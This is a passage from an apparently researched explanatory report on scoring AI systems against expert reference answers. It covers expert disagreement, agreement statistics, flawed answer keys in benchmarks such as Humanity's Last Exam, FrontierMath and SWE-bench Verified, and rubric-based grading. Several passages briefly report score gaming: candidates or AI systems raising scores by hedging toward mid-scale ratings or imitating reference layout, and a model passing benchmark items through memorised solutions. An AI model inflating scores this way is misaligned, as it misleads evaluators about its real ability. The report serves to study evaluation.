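An expert's key therefore seems to contain a lot of general good sense and less specialist knowledge, and a system could score well on good sense alone. Lievens and Motowidlo (2015), in *Situational Judgment Tests*, describe an experiment in which researchers removed the description of the situation from a teamwork test and left only the possible actions. For 71 per cent of the items, this made no difference to how many people answered correctly, so the test hadn't depended much on judging situations. A tester of AI systems could likewise remove the case file from each item. If the scores barely fell, the test would be measuring general knowledge and not the ability to use the file.

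Candidates can also match the experts more closely without knowing more. On tests where candidates rate each action, the experts' average ratings tend to fall near the middle of the scale. Sullivan and colleagues cite a simulation in which avoiding the ends of the scale raised scores by up to 1.57 standard deviations, enough to move an average candidate above roughly 94 per cent of the others. Under some scoring rules, an AI system might gain similarly by learning the usual length and layout of the reference answers.

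Sullivan and colleagues also advise developers to avoid situations where "get more information" is the best action, because candidates would find it too obvious. On the tenant item, Answer B sought more information and received no credit under a checklist taken from the lawyer's reference.

### How AI benchmarks compare

Personnel psychologists could compare keys because they had supervisors' ratings as an outside measure. Most AI benchmarks have nothing equivalent. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model then screened out clearly unsuitable papers. Twenty-nine specialists checked the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was said to measure, its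 tasks, its scoring method and the justification given for its claims.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scored at least partly by exact match with the expected answer | 81.3% |
| Used an LLM judge for at least part of the scoring | 17.1% |
| Used human ratings for at least part of the scoring | 13.0% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
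| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Presented any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Exact matching is reasonable for questions with one short answer, so its popularity isn't necessarily a problem. The low figure for statistics is harder to justify, because without an estimate of uncertainty, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead would hold for a different selection of questions. The 53.4 per cent may also overstate how many papers offered good evidence, since it includes those whose evidence was weak.

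The review covers academic benchmarks, including many whose answers were not written by experts, and excludes tests that companies release without peer review. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524, so the percentages are approximate.

Broader claims about what a test measures need more justification. In a worked example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more justification for treating it as a test of logical reasoning. Models have also done markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in their training data. A memorised answer is poor evidence of how a system would handle a new problem.

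### Why testers use references anyway

One reason to use expert-written answers as references is cost, since experts write them only once, however many systems the testers score. References also make tests easier to repeat. Huyen gives the example of an application whose coherence score rises from 90 to 92 per cent in a month. If someone changed the AI judge or its instructions in the meantime, nobody can tell whether the application improved. Fixed references keep one part of the comparison constant, but the testers also have to keep the judge constant.

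Anyone can also inspect a written reference and dispute it. Krumdick and colleagues could correct the faulty MT-Bench references because they could read them. An expert who only rates an output 4 out of 5 leaves much less to check. Testers who accept a criticism can change the reference or the scoring rule and rescore the answers they already have, much as De Leng and colleagues scored one set of applicants' responses in 28 ways.

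These advantages matter most when the score is used to support a modest claim. For example, a developer who runs the same 200 items after every update can notice a sudden drop in the score without knowing exactly what it measures, and can then read the answers that changed.

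## What happens when experts disagree about the ideal answer?

When experts disagree about an item, the testers have to decide which answers earn credit, and their decision can change a system's score even though its output stays the same. The right decision depends on why the experts disagree. One may have made a mistake, which checking the answers again would fix. Rechecking won't resolve the disagreement if the experts read an unclear question differently, if some know the subject better than others, or if they follow different schools of practice or value different outcomes.

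### Why experts disagree

An expert who disagrees with the others may have made a slip, like a lawyer who writes 14 days for a deadline she knows is 30, or may hold a considered minority view. Testers who have only the experts' votes can't easily tell which. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset that addresses this problem with two rounds of annotation. In the first round, four annotators decided whether the first text in each of 500 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and they explained each label. In the second, they judged whether each of the 1,933 labels, with its explanation, was valid. A label that even its own annotator rejects on a second reading was probably a slip. A label that the others accept after reading the explanation is more likely a legitimate alternative. The second round took 7,732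 judgments, which would be a lot to ask of lawyers or doctors.

When experts disagree because a question is unclear, the testers have to rewrite it or accept more than one answer. For example, the tenant in the deposit item doesn't name a place, so one lawyer may give the deadline for Berlin and another the deadline for Boston. A checker would find both answers correct.

Experts also differ in how well they know the particular subject. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied this with five experts, mostly computer scientists, who assessed long research reports written by AI systems. Some reports answered existing questions that the experts had picked as close to their field, and others answered questions the experts had written about topics they knew intimately. The experts and an LLM judge separately marked passages as irrelevant to the question.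 The experts then reviewed 151 passages on which they had disagreed with the judge, drawn from ten questions of each kind, and saw the judge's reasoning where it was available. They could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective.

The experts kept their own verdict at similar rates in both conditions, 15 to 17 per cent of the time. They switched to the judge's verdict more often on questions merely close to their field, while on their own topics they more often called the difference subjective, treating both verdicts as defensible. The contrast between the conditions was statistically significant (p = 0.004). The result is tentative because the study had only five experts and used questions chosen for high disagreement. The experts had also written the questions on their own topics, so the study can't separate the effect of knowing a topic from the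 effect of knowing what one meant to ask.

Well-qualified experts may disagree because they prefer different approaches. One housing lawyer sends clients to court the day after the deadline, while another always tries mediation first. *Learning-by-Concordance Approach in Health Professions Education*, a review of training methods, notes that clinical problems also often have several valid solutions. If the lawyer who prefers court writes the reference answer, it favours systems that recommend court, however many colleagues check it for errors.

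Experts may agree on the facts and still want different outcomes. One lawyer may care most about the tenant's money, while another worries about the reference the tenant will need from the landlord to rent the next flat. Chemists may also disagree, because their values differ, about whether a system should answer a question whose answer has both industrial and military uses.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model predict the exact scores that each of nine experts had given to business proposals that AI systems generated from patents. Averaged over experts and versions of the model, accuracy was 36 per cent for technical validity and 34 per cent for market size, but only 6 per cent for whether the product met a real need and 4 per cent for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the low figures to outside knowledge and value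 judgments that the proposal's text doesn't contain. But estimating a market surely takes outside knowledge too, and the model was much more accurate there. They also used a single small model from 2024, so some of the errors may reflect that model's limitations.

The experts had described in a questionnaire how they assigned scores. When the team also used these criteria to adjust the model, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts judge partly by tacit knowledge, or that they rationalised their scores afterwards. If so, the answers that score well on an expert's checklist may not be the ones that expert would prefer on reading them.

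When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5 per cent of their own scores stayed the same, while 37.5 per cent rose by a point and 25 per cent fell by a point. These shares are all exact eighths, so the sample may have been very small. Still, if one expert's scores shift this much, some of the disagreement between two experts has nothing to do with their schools or values.

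### Measuring agreement

Kappa, the chance-corrected measure introduced earlier, is the usual way to report how far experts agree. Suppose two lawyers mark 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable and give the same verdict on 80, so observed agreement is 0.8. Each accepts half of the answers, so two people tossing coins would agree half the time, and chance agreement is 0.5:

kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

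The lawyers have achieved 60 per cent of the possible improvement over chance.

Kappa can also be low when experts agree on nearly everything. Suppose each lawyer accepts 95 of the 100 answers and they give the same verdict on 92. Chance agreement is now 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, because two people who accept almost everything will usually agree. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, although the lawyers agree more often than before.

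In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had experts check a benchmark of engineering problems. A program generates each problem, its answer and every intermediate quantity from a template, so a mistake in a template would affect every problem made from it. Three experts in each of five branches of engineering reviewed 30 templates, which the team had mixed with four deliberately faulty ones. The experts also worked one problem from each template by hand before seeing the solution.

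Every expert rejected all four faulty templates, and 459 of the 504 comparable hand calculations came within 1 per cent of the program's value. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.589 for the decision to approve a template. Gull and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the high approval rate. They also report 0.914 on Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less affected by a high approval rate. Kappa can therefore mislead in either direction when reported without the rates of approval and agreement.

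The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study couldn't settle most questions by calculation, as the engineers could. When two of them ranked the same reports by overall quality, they agreed on 55 per cent of the pairs. In many of the disagreements, only one expert had declared a tie. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9 per cent if such cases earn half credit, but half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5 per cent, so their rule must have been more generous.

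Experts also agreed more often when comparing a pair of systems far apart in quality (73.1 per cent) than when comparing the two best systems (55.3 per cent). They weighed the qualities of a report differently too. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims.

### What a majority answer conceals

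Suppose five housing lawyers consider whether a tenant should file a claim now or send one more letter. Three choose the claim and two choose the letter. If the testers use the majority answer as the key, a system that recommends the claim gets full marks on the item. On a whole test of such items, a system could score 100 per cent even though two in five experts would disagree with each of its answers.

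Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, use the same 60 per cent to estimate how a human expert would do on the test. Let p be the share of the panel that chose the majority answer. They assume that another expert with similar training would choose it with probability p, independently on each item. The expected accuracy of that expert on a set of equally disputed items is then simply p. For a mixed test, it is the average over groups of items, where group k has nₖ items and a majority share of pₖ:

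expected accuracy = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

On a 100-item test, a panel of five lawyers might agree unanimously on 60 items, split 4 to 1 on 20 and split 3 to 2 on the other 20. A sixth lawyer who sides with the majority as often as the panel members did should expect to score (60 × 1 + 20 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6) ÷ 100, or 88 per cent. Her chance of getting at least 80 items right would be about 1 in 60,000 if the panel had split 3 to 2 on every item, and about 99 per cent if nine experts in ten had agreed on each one.

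Elangovan and colleagues derive a similar formula for F1, which testers often use when they want to know how well a system finds a particular condition. If m is the share of items on which the majority says the condition is present, then:

expected F1 = 2mp ÷ (2mp + 1 − p)

With p at 0.9, expected F1 is 0.90 when half of the patients have the condition, 0.64 when one in ten has it, and 0.15 when one in a hundred has it. The doctor is equally consistent each time, but when nearly everyone is healthy, even a few departures from the majority produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

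The team tested the formulas on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a hospital collection. Five radiologists had labelled each X-ray, and three others took the test. The three had an average accuracy of 0.95 on X-rays where the five were unanimous, and 0.63 where the five had split 3 to 2, close to the predicted 0.60.

Split items also made the gap between people and machines look smaller. On unanimous X-rays, the radiologists were 98 per cent accurate at recognising support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, while Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 were both 72 per cent accurate. On X-rays with a 3–2 split, the radiologists were 67 per cent accurate and the models 62 and 60 per cent. A test made up of disputed X-rays would therefore have shown a gap of 5 to 7 points instead of 26. Disputed items can distort the ranking of models in the same way.

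The result for enlarged hearts looks even more dramatic, but the evidence is weaker. Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by 0.02 in F1 on all the X-rays and by 0.35 on the 162 unanimous ones. Only about six of the 162 showed an enlarged heart, so one or two different readings would have changed the second gap substantially.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend that testers report results separately for each level of agreement, along with the number of items and experts behind each figure. This requires several experts per item and leaves fewer items in each group. Items that all the experts agree on are probably easier than average, so a high score on them doesn't show how a system handles difficult cases.

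A system can score above the expected accuracy. If it is trained on thousands of majority verdicts, it could learn to predict them better than any single expert does. It would then outscore the experts, although its advice might be no better than theirs.

### Adjudication and additional references

Testers most often resolve a disagreement by adjudication, in which a further expert decides or the panel discusses the item until it agrees. This works well when the disagreement comes from a slip. It can also work when the disagreement comes from unequal expertise, if the adjudicator knows the subject better than the others. Adjudication takes time, and Gull and colleagues needed six rounds of review and revision before all three experts had approved every template.

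When the experts belong to rival schools of thought, however, the adjudicator belongs to one too. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend counting the adjudicator's verdict as one more opinion, since another adjudicator might have decided differently. If two doctors disagree and a third sides with one of them, the majority answer has two thirds of the votes, not all of them. An adjudicated answer key looks as certain as a unanimous one unless the testers publish the original votes.

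Testers can instead keep several references for each item. Each extra reference takes another expert's time, and someone has to decide how to combine the references. Suppose a second lawyer's reference for the deposit item keeps two of the first lawyer's four points and replaces the other two. A system that makes exactly the second lawyer's four points scores 50 per cent against the first lawyer's reference and 100 per cent against the second's.

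If the testers count only the best match, the system's score is 100 per cent. If they average the two scores, it's 75 per cent. If they combine the references into one list of six points, it's 67 per cent. Counting the best match makes sense when the lawyers represent different schools of thought, because a system loses nothing by following either. Combining the lists makes sense when each lawyer forgot something useful. But a combined list can reward an answer that neither lawyer would have given, because it recommends two incompatible courses of action.

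### Scoring against the spread of answers

A more radical remedy is to treat the disagreement as the correct answer. The organisers of the Learning With Disagreements shared tasks have tried this three times since 2021. The first competition included only one clearly subjective task, recognising humour. The second, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), included only subjective tasks, such as detecting offensive language, because the organisers considered a single combined label plainly unsuitable for such tasks.

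The 2025 edition covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and the VariErr sentence pairs. In one paraphrase item, four annotators rated on a scale from −5 to 5 whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5, and the average of 1.25 doesn't reflect any annotator's view. Instead of averaging, the organisers gave each of the four ratings a share of 0.25 and asked systems to predict the whole distribution.

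For irony, where the answer is yes or no, they scored each prediction by its Manhattan distance from the annotators' answers:

distance = sum, over the possible answers, of |predicted share − actual share|

On the lawyers' 3–2 item, a system that predicts 60 per cent for the claim and 40 per cent for the letter has a distance of 0, which is perfect. One that predicts 100 per cent for the claim has a distance of |1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4| = 0.8. For graded scales, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are, so predicting 4 when the annotator chose 5 gives a smaller distance than predicting −5.

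Scoring systems against the spread of expert answers doesn't make a disputed item much better for identifying expertise. A system that knows nothing about housing law and always predicts 50–50 is only 0.2 away from the experts' split on the 3–2 item, but 1 away on a unanimous item. Elangovan and colleagues argue similarly that changing the metric can't fix a test on which experts mostly disagree.

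Fifteen teams submitted predictions in 2025. The best average distance on irony was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that always predicted the most common distribution. In a second contest, systems predicted each annotator's own label. The winning system got 28.9 per cent of the irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for a baseline that always chose the most common label. On the VariErr pairs, where systems could use the annotators' explanations, the best error rate was 12.4 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for the same baseline.

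The three leading systems all predicted each annotator's labels first and derived the spread of labels from those predictions. The overall winner gained a lot from examples of each annotator's earlier labels and almost nothing from details such as age and gender.

These results show that systems can learn to predict the judgements of particular people. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well the systems would predict someone new. Many of the annotators were crowd workers, not specialists, and professional disagreements may be harder to predict. Predicting judgements is also a different ability from giving advice, since a system could predict exactly how many lawyers favour each course and still explain either one poorly to the tenant.

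### The script concordance test

For decades, medical schools have had a way to give credit for minority answers. In a script concordance test, a candidate reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then rates how a new piece of information affects the case for it. For example, a doctor suspects that a patient with chest pain has a blood clot in the lung, and the candidate learns that the patient has just taken a long flight. The rating scale might run from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

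Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain that the score reflects how far the candidate's judgments agree with those of a panel of experts. Under the usual rule, the most popular answer earns full credit and the others earn credit in proportion:

credit = experts who chose the candidate's answer ÷ experts who chose the most popular answer

If the panel splits 3 to 2, the majority answer earns 3/3 and the minority answer earns 2/3. The lawyers' item shows how much the choice of rule matters:

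| Scoring rule | File the claim (3 lawyers) | Send the letter (2 lawyers) |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority answer | 100% | 0% |
| Average match with the five lawyers | 60% | 40% |
| Match with any lawyer's answer | 100% | 100% |
| Script concordance credit | 100% | 67% |

Partial credit avoids treating a respectable minority view as an error, but the formula uses only the number of votes. If the two lawyers who chose the letter had misread the question, a candidate who made the same mistake would still earn two thirds of a point. If they were the only two who specialised in deposits, their answer would probably deserve more credit than the majority's. Fournier and colleagues also note that the test relies on the inference that a candidate who agrees closely with the panel has used the information well.

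The method also has practical drawbacks. According to *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, building and scoring the tests takes time and several specialists. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* adds that clear feedback is difficult to give, presumably because an answer that earns two thirds of a point is not clearly wrong.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* presents a benchmark of 750 script concordance items from ten medical datasets. The researchers compared four language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians still in specialist training, and 300 fully qualified attending physicians. GPT-4o scored highest of the models, at 63.6 per cent. The models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. They also did much worse than they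 usually do on medical multiple-choice questions.

McCoy and colleagues published a larger version, with ten models, in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1 per cent. Those models are now more than a year old, so the scores give little idea of what current systems would achieve.

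McCoy and colleagues found that the models chose extreme ratings too often and failed to recognise when new information should change nothing. They call this overconfidence, and in a real clinic it could lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. But the scoring rule may exaggerate the problem. Suppose three experts choose +1 for the long flight and two choose 0. A model that chooses +2 agrees with most of the panel about the direction, but it earns nothing, the same as a model that chooses −2. Testers could measure this effect by also scoring direction alone. If the models then came much closer to the physicians, a good part of the gap would reflect how the models use the rating scale.

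## What if the expert's answer is wrong, or worse than the system's?

Scoring rules treat the reference answer as the best possible answer. A system therefore loses credit for a correct answer when the reference is wrong, and it can lose credit for a better answer when the reference is correct but mediocre. Testers can find wrong reference answers by rechecking the item, but to find mediocre ones, someone has to compare them with other answers without knowing who wrote each.

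### Wrong answers in the key

A key error is an item whose reference answer is wrong. Let e be the share of items with key errors, a the share of sound items that a system answers correctly, and w the share of faulty items on which the system gives the same wrong answer as the expert:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × w

A system that is always right has a = 1 and w = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If the answer key is wrong on 5 per cent of the items, the system scores 95 per cent. A system that matched the key on every item, including the experts' mistakes, would score 100 per cent and rank higher.

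A loss of 5 points may seem tolerable, but developers of difficult tests often discard every item that current models can already answer. Suppose they start with 1,000 items, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models solve 90 per cent of the 950 sound items. The filter removes those 855 items and leaves 95 sound ones. It removes none of the 50 faulty items, because a model that answers one of them correctly appears to have failed. Wrong keys now make up 50 of the remaining 145 items, or about 34 per cent. In general:

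share of wrong keys after filtering = e ÷ (e + (1 − e) × (1 − s))

where s is the share of sound items that the models solve. The problem gets worse as the models improve:

| Sound items the models solve | Wrong keys among the remaining items | Score of a system that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 34% | 66% |
| 99% | 84% | 16% |

The calculation assumes that the models never match a wrong key. If they matched one in five of the wrong keys, perhaps because the experts had made common mistakes, the filter would remove ten of the faulty items, and the 34 per cent figure would fall to 30 per cent.

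### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built with this kind of filter. Specialists in dozens of subjects wrote its 2,500 questions, each with one short or multiple-choice answer. The organisers tried each question on leading language models before submission and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers commented on the remaining questions, and then the organisers and expert reviewers decided which to approve.

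FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent specialists to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent. The other 20 per cent depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers later did their own check and put the error rate at 18 per cent.

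In the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus quotes a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of it. A chemist could reasonably object that a few short-lived atoms don't count as part of the Earth's matter, or that oganesson might not be a gas. A system that answered radon, the rarest noble gas in nature, would get no credit.

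Ríos blames the selection rule for the high error rate. The calculation above makes this plausible, but the review process may also have been too light. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. An audit of the rejected questions would help separate the two explanations. If the filter concentrated the errors, the rejected questions should have a far lower share of wrong answers than those that passed.

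### FrontierMath

More careful vetting doesn't always prevent errors in the answer key. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer can't confirm an answer quickly.

Epoch AI reported in a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

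Tier 4, the hardest group, originally had 50 problems, and Epoch corrected or removed 19 of them. If a correct system had lost the point on all 19, it could have scored at most 62 per cent. The real ceiling was probably somewhat higher, because "errors" may include badly worded questions as well as wrong answers, and a system can sometimes guess what a badly worded question means. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led the corrected tier in June with 88 per cent. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an index of Epoch's posts, notes that the correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

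The review also shows that when several strong models independently reach the same answer and it differs from the key, testers have good reason to check that item first.

### SWE-bench Verified

In programming tests, the reference is often a set of automatic checks based on an expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each, a system reads a report of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. It passes if its code passes the tests that come with the human programmer's fix, which the system never sees.

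When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it tried to remove faulty problems by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these 138 problems.

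In 35.5 per cent, the tests passed only solutions that shared a particular detail with the human one. For one problem, the tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. A system could fix the bug perfectly and still fail because it gave its function another name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but the human programmer had fixed three, and the tests covered all three. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

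The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a model often failed and so were more likely to be faulty. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If a system couldn't pass any of them by skill alone, the highest score it could earn was about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, so nearly all the remaining room for improvement was in faulty problems.

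A system can still pass such problems if it has seen the reference solution in its training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. On a test with known key errors, a score above 1 − e may therefore be a sign of memorised answers.

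OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results, now labels it "Flawed".

An audit of failed items also misses any mistake that the system and the expert share, because the system passes and nobody rechecks the item. Correcting only the failures will therefore tend to raise scores. Auditors could estimate how many passes are wrong by also checking a random sample of them.

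### References that are correct but inferior

Suppose a third system gives the tenant Answer C, which covers the written request, the deadline and the small claims court, as the lawyer's reference does. It recommends the move-in inspection report, which the landlord signed and could hardly dispute, instead of the photographs. Many lawyers might consider this better advice than the reference. But Answer C scores 3/4 on the checklist, the same as Answer A, which makes a false claim about the police.

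Fact-checking would not reveal the problem, because the reference contains no error. Testers need qualified judges to choose the better of two answers without knowing who wrote them.

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison with 16 contract law professors from 14 US law schools. All taught from the same casebook, a collection of court decisions and commentary. Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind first-year students ask after class, and the team selected 40. Ten were about a particular case or legal code, ten about a legal doctrine, ten about how the law would apply to invented facts, and ten about the policy behind a rule. In one invented case, a person promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race, then shouts "I revoke" when the swimmers are halfway.

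Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook, also answered questions. The team told both AI systems to roughly match the length of the professors' own sample answers, usually 50 to 108 words.

Finally, the professors compared two unlabelled answers to each question and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could also flag either answer as harmful to learning. They never judged their own answers and couldn't declare a tie. They made 2,918 comparisons, some between the two AI systems.

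| Result | AI systems | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of AI–professor comparisons won | 75.33% | 24.67% |
| Average share of judges who flagged an answer as harmful | 3.53% | 12.06% |

All 16 judges preferred the AI answers overall, each in at least 56 per cent of comparisons. The systems won by similar margins on all four kinds of question. Removing answers by professors who didn't teach the topic or had needed to look something up barely changed the results.

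The quality of the professors' answers varied widely. The best professor won 51.15 per cent of comparisons with the AI systems and the worst won 2.96 per cent. Their harm rates ranged from 1 to 39.75 per cent. All of them were law professors who taught the subject, so testers can't rely on credentials alone to choose who should write reference answers. If the organisers of a shared task had used these answers as references, they would have given perfect scores to answers that other professors usually liked less than the AI systems' answers.

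### How far the contracts study goes

The team asked the professors to imagine a long line of students waiting, to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer, and to avoid research if possible. The contracts study therefore shows that AI systems can beat a professor's quick answer. With an hour to research and write, professors might do much better, and their harm rate would probably fall.

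Length may explain part of the preference. Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of the writing, including length, readability and references to legal authority. Longer answers won more often, even though the systems had a word limit. Answers that were easier to read or used teaching devices such as guiding questions won less often. But the AI systems won more often than the seven features together would predict, so the judges were probably responding to content as well.

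The professors may also agree less about what makes a good answer than the study suggests. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the judges shared a professional standard, because two judges who saw the same pair of answers agreed more often than 52 per cent of the time, the minimum possible with a win rate of 76 per cent. A more demanding test is to compare their agreement with chance. Two judges who each picked the AI answer at random 76 per cent of the time would agree on about 64 per cent of pairs (0.76² + 0.24²). The actual judges agreed on about 77 per cent of pairs for policy questions, which is clearly higher, but on 68 per cent for cases and codes and 65 per cent for the other two kinds. Outside policy questions, much of the agreement could come from a general liking for the AI answers.

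Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part, and professors from the highest-ranked law schools were over-represented. The judges chose what they would give a student, but the study didn't measure whether students learned more from it.

The two systems date from 2025. To include newer ones, the team used another language model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge. Llama-4 Maverick matched the professors' majority choice about as often as the professor who agreed most with colleagues did. In 42,652 further comparisons, it ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI system above the average professor.

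### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics instead of reference answers to score replies in 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*). Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, one reply earns 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another loses 8 for telling a patient to take a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing one.

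With a rubric, a system can in principle score higher than the physicians who wrote it would. But the physicians still decide what earns credit, so a system loses points because of an outdated criterion just as it would with an outdated reference answer.

A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Agnoli and colleagues checked it on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, slightly above the 0.681 the physicians scored against each other. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a physician in this task, but physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. The comparison also doesn't test whether the criteria are medically right or complete.

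Agnoli and colleagues then used the rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and graded 3,474 overviews. The overviews earned 38.2 per cent of the available points overall, with 54.2 per cent on accuracy criteria but only 21.6 per cent on completeness criteria. On questions for which the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2 per cent of the overviews contained it.

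### Do the criteria reward length?

A less worrying possible explanation for the low completeness score is that the overviews were short. They averaged 283 words, while the rubrics had a median of 12 criteria. About 70 per cent of all criteria added points, and longer answers have more chances to earn them. Suppose a rubric has eight positive criteria worth 5 points each. A short answer that meets four scores 50 per cent, and one twice as long that meets all eight scores 100 per cent, if the extra text triggers no penalty. Repetition and padding earn nothing, but a system can still raise its score by covering everything a physician might have thought of.

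The extra advice may be what patients need. If someone asks about a bump on the head, a reply that leaves out the warning signs of a serious injury is worse than one that includes them, even if it is shorter. In another conversation, extra advice might make the one instruction that matters easy to miss, and you can't tell the two cases apart from the completeness score.

A direct test would be to have one system answer each question in 150, 300 and 600 words, score the answers against the rubric, and ask physicians to choose among them blind. If scores rose with length but physicians did not prefer the longer answers, the rubric would be rewarding length itself. If physicians also preferred the longer answers, the scores would at least match their judgement, though a patient might still choose differently.

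### Entering the reference in the contest

Organisers can look for weak references by adding them, unlabelled, to the answers under evaluation. In a translation contest, for example, bilingual raters could judge a professional translation alongside the machine translations. If they repeatedly ranked several systems above the professional, closeness to the professional's version would no longer be a sensible goal for the next contest.

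The result depends on the rater, as the 2025 Sensemaking shared task showed. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) describes a contest in which "Teacher" systems wrote questions about a text, "Student" systems answered them, and "Evaluator" systems graded the answers from 0 to 100. The Evaluators read the text, the question and one answer at a time. The organisers also had them grade the "gold" answers, which came from experts or directly from the source material.

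One set of questions came from a Czech database of fact-checked political statements. The Student received a statement and up to five explanations written by fact-checkers, and had to pick the explanation that belonged to the statement and say whether the statement was true. A complete answer could be as short as "TRUE, SECTION A". The organisers' Evaluator, which used the small model GPT-4.1-nano, gave the gold answers an average score of 45.00 and the Students' answers 77.78.

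The systems could hardly have improved on the gold answers, despite these averages, because the gold answers recorded which explanation belonged to which statement and what the fact-checkers had concluded. Another Evaluator, based on Gemma 3, gave the same gold answers 100 and the Students' answers 66.56. GPT-4.1-nano itself rated the gold answers higher than the Students' across all the expert-made questions, by 80.94 to 63.71. The most likely explanation is that it couldn't work out the right answer to this kind of question. Its ratings of the gold answers to these questions had a standard deviation of 48.70, close to the highest possible for an average of 45, so it must have given most of them a mark near 0 or near 100.

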